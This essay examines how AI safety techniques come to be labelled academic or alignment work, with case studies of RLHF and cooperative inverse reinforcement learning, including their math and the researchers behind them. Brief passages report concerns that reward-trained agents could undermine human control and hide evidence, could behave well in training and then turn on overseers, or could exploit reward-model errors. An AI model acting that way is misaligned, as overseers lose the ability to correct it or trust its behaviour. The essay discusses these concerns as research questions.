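# Boundary-spanning researchers and the "academic" and "alignment-community" labels for AI safety techniques

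## What the two labels mean and how researchers cross between them

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or, in the worst case, an advanced system that escapes human control. Much of its practical output is techniques, which are reusable methods for training, looking inside or testing a model. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies have all produced such techniques, and many have worked in more than one of the three. People in the field still tend to sort techniques by origin into "academic" and "alignment-community" work. They also argue about the sorting, because reputation and funding depend partly on who gets credit.

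A dispute from 2023 shows how awkward it can be to apply the two labels. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented methods for reading and controlling what a language model represents internally, such as whether it is lying. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel and a founder of the main workshop on analysing language models, called the work important but complained that it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, quote this as one of several complaints by university researchers about newcomers who kept rediscovering old results. But the last author on the criticised paper was Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who had himself defended academic norms a few months earlier by criticising a forum post by alignment researchers for making too little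 comparison with published papers.

### Language models, weights and activations

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the end and computing again.

The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the network turns input into output. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever a user types, until someone trains the model further (fine-tuning) or edits them directly.

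Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text, so they differ with every input. A researcher can read them, or modify them during the computation, without changing the weights.

Credit for activation engineering can depend on whether changing a model's activations is considered different from changing its weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) has a table of earlier ways to control a model, with one column for methods that change weights and another for methods that change activations. The rows record how researchers found the change to make, for example by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning or by comparing its activations on two contrasting prompts. The more a reader sees the two columns as ways of doing the same thing, the more precursors they will find, meaning earlier works that already contain a substantial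 part of the technique.

### What each label covers

The "academic" label implies that a technique came from university research and spread through conferences and journals. The institutions behind the label are computer science departments, large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and, for work on language, the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). People usually associate the label with peer review, though peer review separates the two groups less than it once did. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, describes machine learning researchers of every kind posting papers before peer review. Much of the audience has already read the big papers by the time of the conference.

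The alignment community is the network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forums that formed around the risk of advanced AI escaping human control. Its oldest institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Its main public venues are the forum LessWrong and a more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where newcomers must earn existing members' trust before joining, even if they work on alignment professionally. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research are nonprofits that do technical work, and a training programme called MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors.

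Members of the alignment community give practical reasons for staying outside the academic system. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, most work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, circulated through forums, chat servers and invitation-only workshops. They also report that some alignment researchers argued against publication because it could speed up dangerous capabilities.

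Funding moves between the two communities more freely than the papers did, and university papers commonly have alignment funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among its top concerns. According to Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, including universities. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which if anything makes the article's criticism of the community somewhat more credible.

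Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, fit neither label cleanly. They employ people with doctorates who write papers, but business concerns affect what staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, with most of their comments about appearances and few about rigour. This is one person's account, but it agrees with Transformer's broader finding that companies tightened their control over publication from around 2022. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. The conditions under which OpenAI researchers wrote a paper may therefore differ considerably depending on the year.

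The labs don't clearly belong to the alignment community either. Many people who worried about advanced AI joined them because the labs offered more resources for alignment research than universities did, but these companies are also building the systems that the community worries about.

### Four things a label may describe

When someone calls a technique academic, they may be referring to the people who made it, the institution that employed them, the motive for the work or the earlier work it builds on. A technique is often academic in some of these senses but not others, and *Representation Engineering* is a good example because all four are fairly easy to check.

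Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community around it, and as traditional language research if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL. This rule captures habits, such as what researchers read and whom they expect to convince, but it also produces odd results. The paper by Zou and colleagues is listed as mechanistic interpretability because of who wrote it, although its method belongs in the other group. Zou and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability that studies patterns across whole populations of neurons instead of individual circuits.

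By a strict count of affiliations, however, the paper is mostly academic, which would surprise readers who know it only from the dispute. Thirteen of its 21 authors list a university, eleven list the Center for AI Safety, and four list both, including the first author, Andy Zou, who lists Carnegie Mellon as his university.

Zou and colleagues test their methods on honesty and power-seeking, among other things, and attach an "X-Risk Sheet", an appendix on what the research could mean for existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). These choices show an alignment-community motive. But motive is a weak guide to a technique's origin, because the same method works equally well for a user who only wants fewer factual errors.

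Belinkov's objection that Zou and colleagues did not engage with earlier work is strongest on the question of where their ideas came from. They take their guiding idea from cognitive neuroscience and write that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". Their related-work section does cover a decade of university research on word vectors and on probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations. It also cites Belinkov's own survey of probes and a series of blog posts from the alignment community, but engaging with earlier work means more than citing it. Even if the objection is right, most of the earlier work that Belinkov and the paper point to is academic.

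The same paper therefore counts as alignment work because of its authors' network and its motive, and as academic work because most of its authors are academics and most of the research it builds on is academic. People who agree on all of these facts may still disagree about its label.

### Boundary spanners

Sociologists and management researchers studied similar problems long before AI safety existed, and three of their ideas help here. The simplest concerns people who carry knowledge across an organisation's boundary, whom Katz and Tushman call boundary-spanning individuals or gatekeepers. *External Communication and Project Performance* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) compared the performance ratings of projects within a research and development organisation to find out what gatekeepers contribute to the flow of information. *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers*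 (Katz and Tushman, 1981) treats their work as a kind of translation in two steps. An engineer who follows the outside literature has to understand it in its own vocabulary and then restate it in the terms colleagues use.

Tushman and Scanlan (1981) found in a field study, *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals*, that the characteristics of boundary spanners depended on the kind of work their unit did and on which boundary they crossed. They also found that people who spanned one boundary often spanned another.

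The gatekeeper in these studies stays with one employer and talks to outsiders, whereas AI safety researchers change employers or hold two posts at once. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded ARC, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project inside ARC, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Such moves can hide the translation step. When a researcher brings a method from an old job to a new one, readers of the new paper see only the new affiliation, and a label based on institution then reflects where the method was last written up.

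### Boundary-work

Drawing a boundary is a different activity from crossing one. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists publicly describe science to set it apart from rival activities, which he called boundary-work. He argued that they choose the description that best supports their claim to authority or resources.

His main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public support for science. When Tyndall contrasted science with religion, he described it as empirical and practically useful. When he contrasted it with engineering, whose practitioners had a far better record of useful inventions, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. The two descriptions conflict, but each was effective against a particular competitor. Earlier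 in the century, anatomists in Edinburgh had fought to exclude phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, from science. Its leading advocate, George Combe, was refused a university chair.

Gieryn explicitly rejects reading this as an accusation of bad faith. Science really is both empirical and theoretical, and Tyndall picked whichever true feature suited the occasion. The same goes for the AI cases. A professor who asks for a fuller related-work section is upholding a norm that helps readers judge what is new, and is also, whether or not they intend it, asserting that their own field decides what counts as prior work. An alignment researcher who says that academics don't take catastrophic risk seriously may be right about many academics and may also be making a case for a grant. A boundary can be real even when someone benefits from it, but the benefit is a reason to check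 which features they left out.

### Discoveries that people name afterwards

Sometimes a work acquires its label only years after its author finished it. The standard example is Gregor Mendel. In *The Reification of Mendel*, Brannigan (1979) reread Mendel's 1866 paper on peas alongside its early readers and found that Mendel was addressing the hybridists, botanists who crossed plants partly to learn whether crossing could produce new species. He discussed their work at length, and they did not ignore his. One book from 1881 cites the pea experiments 15 times. Textbooks nevertheless long described Mendel as the founder of genetics, ignored in the 1860s and rediscovered in 1900.

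In 1900, other people found new uses for Mendel's paper. Hugo de Vries had just published the same pattern of inheritance. Carl Correns, who had found it independently but published later, named it "Mendel's Law", which credited Mendel rather than de Vries with being first. Soon afterwards, the English biologist William Bateson used Mendel's work in a dispute about evolution that had little to do with the hybridists' questions.

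Brannigan concluded that a theory of discovery should explain "what makes certain happenings discoveries", whereas most theories addressed what causes discoveries to happen. He later developed this view into a book, and Wilson (2017) summarises it in *Science's Imagined Pasts* by calling discovery "an honorific label awarded after the event". Wilson adds that scientists write a small history of this kind in the literature review of every paper. On this view, Zou and colleagues and Belinkov were offering competing histories of the same methods.

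This can be taken too far. Brannigan did not think Mendel's achievement was an illusion, since nobody before Mendel had both recorded the ratios and explained them. The later scientists were wrong about the work's purpose and the tradition it belonged to, and an origin label can contain the same kind of error.

### A test for retrospective construction

Brannigan's method suggests asking, for any AI safety technique, whether the people involved used the division between academic and alignment research when they did the work. Signs that they did would include a paper that positions itself against one side, a choice of venue that they explained in those terms, or a complaint from the time that they belonged to the wrong crowd. Without such signs, if the division first appears years later in an argument over credit, it is a retrospective construction, meaning a category that people applied later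 and that the original researchers did not use.

A yes shows that people were using the division, but the person who used it may have been doing boundary-work, so the features they cited need checking. A no can mislead because two groups can be separate without knowing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many university researchers on language models had no idea that a second community was growing on forums they never read. These researchers would not have mentioned a division, yet it shaped what they read and cited. A no therefore also requires checking whether each side was reading the other.

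The evidence should date from the time of the work where possible, because people often misremember such details. In 1924 de Vries told a historian that he had first come across Mendel in the bibliography of an 1895 book. Brannigan points out that the book seems to have mentioned Mendel only from its 1902 edition onwards. De Vries had probably confused it with an 1892 article by the same author, an innocent mistake that shifted the disputed date of his first encounter with Mendel by three years. A reference list or a dated forum comment is better evidence than an interview given decades later.

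## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a joint lab paper built on university research

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, for example one point for each goal scored. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for cases where nobody knows how to write such a rule. Instead, a second program learns from people's judgements what they want and supplies the reward. AI companies now use the technique to turn language models into chatbots.

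Researchers usually cite Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the frontier labs OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the method worked with the large neural networks of the time. Its six authors came mainly from the two labs, and none listed a university affiliation.

### How the method works

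At the start, the agent acts at random in a simulated world, such as a video game. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from a neural network, the reward model, and not from the game's own score.
2. Software takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare.
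3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, so that it gives more total reward to the clips that people prefer.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent. They also found that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

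The reward model needs a formula that turns rewards into a prediction of the person's choice. For two clips, σ¹ and σ², the predicted probability that the person prefers σ¹ is:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here *o* is what the agent observes at moment *t*, *a* is what it does, and *r̂* is the reward model's estimate for that moment. The formula adds up the estimated reward in each clip, raises *e* (about 2.718) to each total, and divides the first clip's result by the sum of both results.

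Suppose the reward model's estimates add up to 2 for a clip of a robot walking and to 1 for a clip of it stumbling. Then *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the walking clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person picks the walking clip, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person picks the stumbling clip. In the second case, training makes a larger correction, which raises the stumbling clip's total and lowers the walking clip's.

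Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the rewards to an average of zero before the agent trains on them.

They also allow for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5). The correction matters more when one clip looks much better than the other. If the totals differ by 10, a careless answer has a loss of about 10 under the plain formula but at most 3 with the correction.

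### The tasks and the human labour

In most of the tests, the agent had no access to the task's real score, which the researchers used only to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair on average.

| Task | Comparisons | Who compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Contractors, but one of the researchers for two tasks | Usually close to training on the real score |
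| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Mixed: better than training on the real score in Enduro, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Simulated robot running on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The researchers | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

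The experiments with contractors each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its world. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about $25. These figures are good evidence that the method was affordable. The evidence about performance is weaker, because each result with real human feedback comes from a single run. The backflips and other new behaviours had no score to check against, and the researchers judged those clips themselves.

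### What the university work already contained

The main parts of the method existed before 2017. The formula comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for scoring items from pairwise comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use a similar idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Learning a reward model from live human feedback goes back at least to TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009 and Knox developed in a doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin. A person watches the agent and reinforces good behaviour, and the program learns to predict that feedback. TAMER doesn't use pairwise comparisons, and Knox and Stone used it on much simpler tasks that an agent can learn fairly quickly.

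Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag came closest to the full method in a series of papers from 2011 to 2014. Their agent showed its behaviour, a person stated a preference, and the program fitted a reward to these preferences and then improved the agent. Their later tasks were small enough that they could assume the reward was a weighted sum of features they had chosen by hand. Their users compared whole runs of behaviour, which takes far longer than comparing clips.

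In a 2012 NeurIPS paper, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli intended for people to compare short clips, but their experiments used simulated feedback. They also assumed that the reward measured how close the agent's behavior was to some unknown ideal.

Christiano and colleagues cite all of these. They write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons "closely follows" Wilson's. They had an interest in stressing the differences, so these admissions are more credible than a claim of novelty. They also list about ten other papers on learning from human ratings or rankings. One is a 2013 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, so the field already had a name and enough work to survey.

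The researchers claim scale as their new contribution. They replaced the hand-chosen features with neural networks, used non-expert human judges, and moved from robots with four degrees of freedom to ones with dozens. By using short clips, they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times as much human time. They also note that their method can be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework a university group had published the year before.

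Later researchers described the paper similarly. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* presents it as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, credits Christiano and colleagues with the framework and traces the formula to Bradley and Terry.

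The 2017 paper shows no trace of a division between academic and alignment research, though it should if the division had mattered to the people involved. Christiano and colleagues don't position themselves against university research, and they asked some of the people who had done it for comments. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who read drafts, had co-written a 2016 paper that the 2017 paper lists as earlier work. University researchers went on to cite the 2017 paper, so each side was reading the other's work. A strict division between academic and alignment work at the origin of this technique would therefore be one drawn in retrospect.

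### The people who carried the method

Paul Christiano, the first author, had entered the field through both academia and the alignment community before a lab employed him full-time. According to the biography on his website, he has a doctorate from Berkeley in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule learned from examples will hold for new cases. Richard Ngo reports in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the alignment community, that Christiano was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and later at OpenAI, and was a colleague of many of the people in this history.

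Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes the next stage. He first posted about training AI with human judgements in 2015 and started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using only artificial feedback in the first experiments, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory at ARC, and later worked in government.

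By autumn 2026, Christiano held posts in three kinds of institution. In August, he announced in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that he was again ARC's executive director and still spent one day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. He agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government work. A label based on his employer would therefore depend on the month and on which post the labeler chose.

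Ngo objected to the board appointment in a comment on Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026). He said he had resigned from Constellation, a hub for AI safety researchers where he considered Christiano's outlook the strongest influence. He wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with less integrity. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, but the boundary separates people with ties to frontier labs from people without them and doesn't involve university research.

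Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind. He moved to OpenAI in 2021, took over the team that Christiano had led, and later went to Anthropic. His move to OpenAI is a simple case of a researcher taking a method from one lab to another, though both labs had helped develop it.

John Schulman was not an author of the 2017 paper, but the agent in its robotics experiments learned with an algorithm from a 2015 conference paper he wrote with Pieter Abbeel, Michael Jordan and others. He worked at OpenAI from its early days and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped make alignment a subject for experimental machine learning. He also led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI later used to train language models on human feedback. Schulman's algorithms are general-purpose tools, so an account of RLHF's origins that covers only work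 on learning from people would omit him.

### From game clips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models almost immediately. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with the language models of the time, but it wasn't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method in a follow-up paper on writing summaries.

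When the method is applied to language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips of behaviour. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which replaces the sum in the formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

InstructGPT (2022) was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 designed to follow users' instructions. OpenAI first trained the model on example answers written by people, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its answers, and finally applied PPO. The work grew out of Christiano's team, but Ryan Lowe later led it in a separate team. OpenAI reported that its human judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, has suggested that the comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's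 advantage, because it was trained on the preferences of the same kind of judge.

DeepMind and Anthropic soon trained chatbots in a similar way. Anthropic then replaced some of the human judgements with an AI's, in a method called Constitutional AI. Companies now use human comparisons as one part of a longer training process, which also includes tasks whose rewards don't depend on a person comparing answers.

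In his statement on joining the OpenAI board, Christiano writes that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. The 2017 technique is part of the background to this concern, though his statement is about reinforcement learning in general.

### Whether it counts as alignment research

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano explains his motive by a view he has held since 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take highly rated actions. He expected this basic version to run into trouble with more capable systems, because people are bad at judging consequences and an AI could behave well during training and then turn against its overseers too fast for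 them to react.

He was interested in remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. These remedies all involve learning from expensive human feedback, so they need the same machinery as RLHF. But he writes that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought such training was impractical. They therefore had little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted a working version that would get people started on them.

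This account dates from 2023, after critics in the alignment community had begun to argue that RLHF did more harm than good, so it may be tidier than his reasoning was at the time. The 2017 paper supports part of it. The introduction cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives, and it presents the method both as a step towards addressing that danger and as a way to make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks. The main text doesn't mention iterated amplification. However, Christiano's theoretical work on amplification dates from before he joined OpenAI, according to Ngo, who has no wish to flatter him, so the larger plan was probably not an afterthought.

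Christiano rejects what he calls a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He doesn't claim that using RLHF is enough to make work alignment research, and he asks researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure. He also thinks that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. If so, the alignment community's motives may explain when it was developed and by whom, but the technique didn't depend on them.

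Ngo makes a broader criticism of the alignment community's plan, which was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems are able to do. He argues that this plan gave researchers too much freedom, because almost any project can look helpful with the right story about its indirect effects. He writes that Christiano, Irving and Leike had serious theoretical proposals, but that their engineering work quickly diverged from the theory. He sees very little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done differently. The more ambitious methods that were supposed to follow mostly never came.

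Ngo's other examples also concern how people used the word "alignment". Schulman argued that WebGPT, a 2021 system that let a language model browse the web, could be regarded as an alignment project because a model that can look things up will be more honest. In 2021, Anthropic described building a general language assistant as tackling alignment directly. Ngo concludes that "alignment research" no longer works as a rallying cry and that "AI safety" is mainly useful as the name of a social group.

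In the discussion below the essay, he offers a rule that is more useful for labelling than the essay's general verdict. It separates work aimed directly at the hard parts of alignment, work meant to make more of that direct work possible, and work that supports the supporting work. He counts Christiano's theoretical work before OpenAI as direct and RLHF as supporting. He thinks the mistake came when people began treating the supporting work as a central example of alignment research. The rule depends on the researchers' aims, so applying it to RLHF means deciding how far to trust Christiano's account, which Ngo trusts less than Christiano's other writing.

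Ngo is a participant as well as a critic. In 2019 he worked with Leike and Miljan Martic, another author of the 2017 paper, on training virtual characters to follow instructions, in an area where DeepMind was using human feedback. He admits that a desire for prestige and a reluctance to criticise powerful people influenced his choices. He therefore knows first-hand how such reasoning felt, but he is inferring other people's motives, and his evidence supports those inferences less well than it supports the history of who built what.

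Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that the distinction between alignment and capabilities was never a natural one. He argued that researchers who study either will keep running into questions about the other, and that avoiding those questions makes for bad science. He also defended doing RLHF first. If researchers had gone straight to debate, a proposal in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, they couldn't have told whether the debate was helping or whether the human labels alone explained the improvement. Marks's job gives him a stake in the answer, but his point about baselines holds regardless. It doesn't settle which label fits RLHF, though, since a capabilities researcher would want the same baseline.

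One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, suggested measuring how closely benchmark scores track general capabilities. In the study, about half the benchmarks tracked them closely, including those for alignment with human preferences. A better score on following human preferences may therefore mean little more than that a model is more capable. The researcher recommended that people report this correlation for their own benchmark instead of arguing in words that it concerns safety. The test classifies benchmarks by what they measure now and doesn't show who invented the technique or why.

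Another commenter recalled that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a frequent critic of the labs, had publicly praised some of the RLHF work. He was pleased that the team on the follow-up summaries paper had anticipated that a language model trained too hard would start to exploit the reward model's errors, and had measured when that happened. By that standard, an experiment on how RLHF fails can be alignment research even if InstructGPT, which used the same technique, was mainly product development. Ngo called the example surprising and useful, and said it moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

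## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: alignment work from a university group

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the framework that Christiano and colleagues later linked to their own method. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) mathematically describes a machine that serves a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Its origin is almost the reverse of RLHF's, because all four authors listed the computer science department at the University of California, Berkeley, as their affiliation but wrote about a problem that the alignment community had adopted as its own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student at the time, and Stuart Russell, the best known of the four, had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks.

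### What was wrong with watching an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning works out what reward would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to produce behaviour. Russell proposed the idea in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng. Pieter Abbeel, another of the four, later used it with Ng to teach machines from demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning as a simple way to give a robot human values. One is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is rewarding and try to get some for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward.

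The other flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as well as possible, but doing a task well is often a poor way to teach it. Someone making coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare beans are. A good teacher would stop to do this, and a good student would ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

### The game

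CIRL therefore treats the person and the robot as two players on the same side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *Aᴴ* and *Aᴿ* are the actions open to the human and the robot. *T* gives the probability of each next state. *Θ* is the set of goals the person might have, and *R* is a formula for the reward that depends on the actual goal, *θ*. *P₀* gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Play goes as follows:

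1. Chance picks a starting state and a goal. Both players know the odds, but only the human sees the goal.
2. Both players see the current state and choose their actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to its next state, and the players choose again.

The robot earns the reward but can't use it to infer the goal, because its choices may depend only on the states and actions it has observed. To do well, it has to learn the goal from the human's behaviour. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both do so when it raises their shared total reward.

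### An example with paperclips and staples

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the human and the robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*.

Suppose the only possible goals are *θ* = 0.9 (paperclips matter most) and *θ* = 0.1 (staples matter most), and they are equally likely. A robot with no further information should plan for the average, 0.5. It expects 90 paperclips to be worth 45, but 50 of each item to be worth 50, so it makes 50 of each and earns 50.

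If the robot watches the human first, it sees two paperclips or two staples and knows the goal. It then makes 90 of the preferred item, which are worth 81. Watching raises the reward by 31. If the robot could learn the goal only by asking, a question would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the reward by less than 31.

Suppose the two possible goals are *θ* = 0.9 and *θ* = 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human who considers only the two items in front of them makes two paperclips in either case, because at 0.52 two paperclips are worth 1.04 and a mixed pair is worth 1. The robot learns nothing from watching, so it plans for the average, 0.71, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth only 46.8 to a human with the slight preference, who would rather have 50 of each, worth 50. By making a mixed pair, that human gives up 0.04 now and gains 3.2 later, provided the robot infers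 the slight preference from that choice.

In the original example, *θ* can be any number from 0 to 1. A mixed pair leads the robot to make 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Two paperclips lead it to make 90 more, for a total of 2*θ* + 90*θ* = 92*θ*. The mixed pair is better than two paperclips when *θ* is below 51/92, or about 0.55, and better than two staples when *θ* is above 41/92, or about 0.45. A human who ignored the robot would make a mixed pair only if *θ* were exactly 0.5.

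### What the paper proves and what it assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a task, even when the robot expects one. They also prove that once the robot has finished learning, it should act on its average estimate of the goal, as in the calculations above.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also shows that the game can be reduced to a standard planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information. Problems in which two partners hold different private information are among the hardest in planning, and the computation can grow doubly exponentially. In CIRL, only the goal is private, so the game can be treated as if a single coordinator, who doesn't know the goal, gave the human a plan for each possible goal and told the robot what to do. The players can therefore do as well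 as possible by basing their choices only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it gives to each goal.

With three human actions, the coordinator still has to consider 3², or 9, plans for the human at each step if there are two goals, and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, if there are ten. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), including Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, removed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human knows the goal and everything the robot knows. Their method could handle larger problems and no longer required a perfectly rational human.

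The 2016 paper also reports an experiment in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find rewarding squares by itself. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly chosen goals, teaching demonstrations did better than expert ones on all three measures. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly good at the task but not perfect. The experiment supports the mathematics, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that real users teach this way.

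The assumptions are strong. The human knows their own goal exactly, the goal never changes, and the robot's list of possible goals includes the true one. The best joint strategy also requires the two to have agreed beforehand how to behave. Without that agreement, the robot in the second version of the office example might be convinced that humans always take the best immediate reward, and it would then find that neither goal explains a mixed pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming both players with a shared strategy is impossible in reality, and they leave how two independent players might reach one to later work.

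### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The group's home became the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell leads at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended the first large grant, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch the center. The announcement on CHAI's website is dated 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016).

The CIRL paper first appeared online in June 2016, so the idea came before the grant. The acknowledgements list the center, so either a later revision added it or the group was using the name before the launch. They also list the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The work therefore had both alignment and conventional scientific funding from early on.

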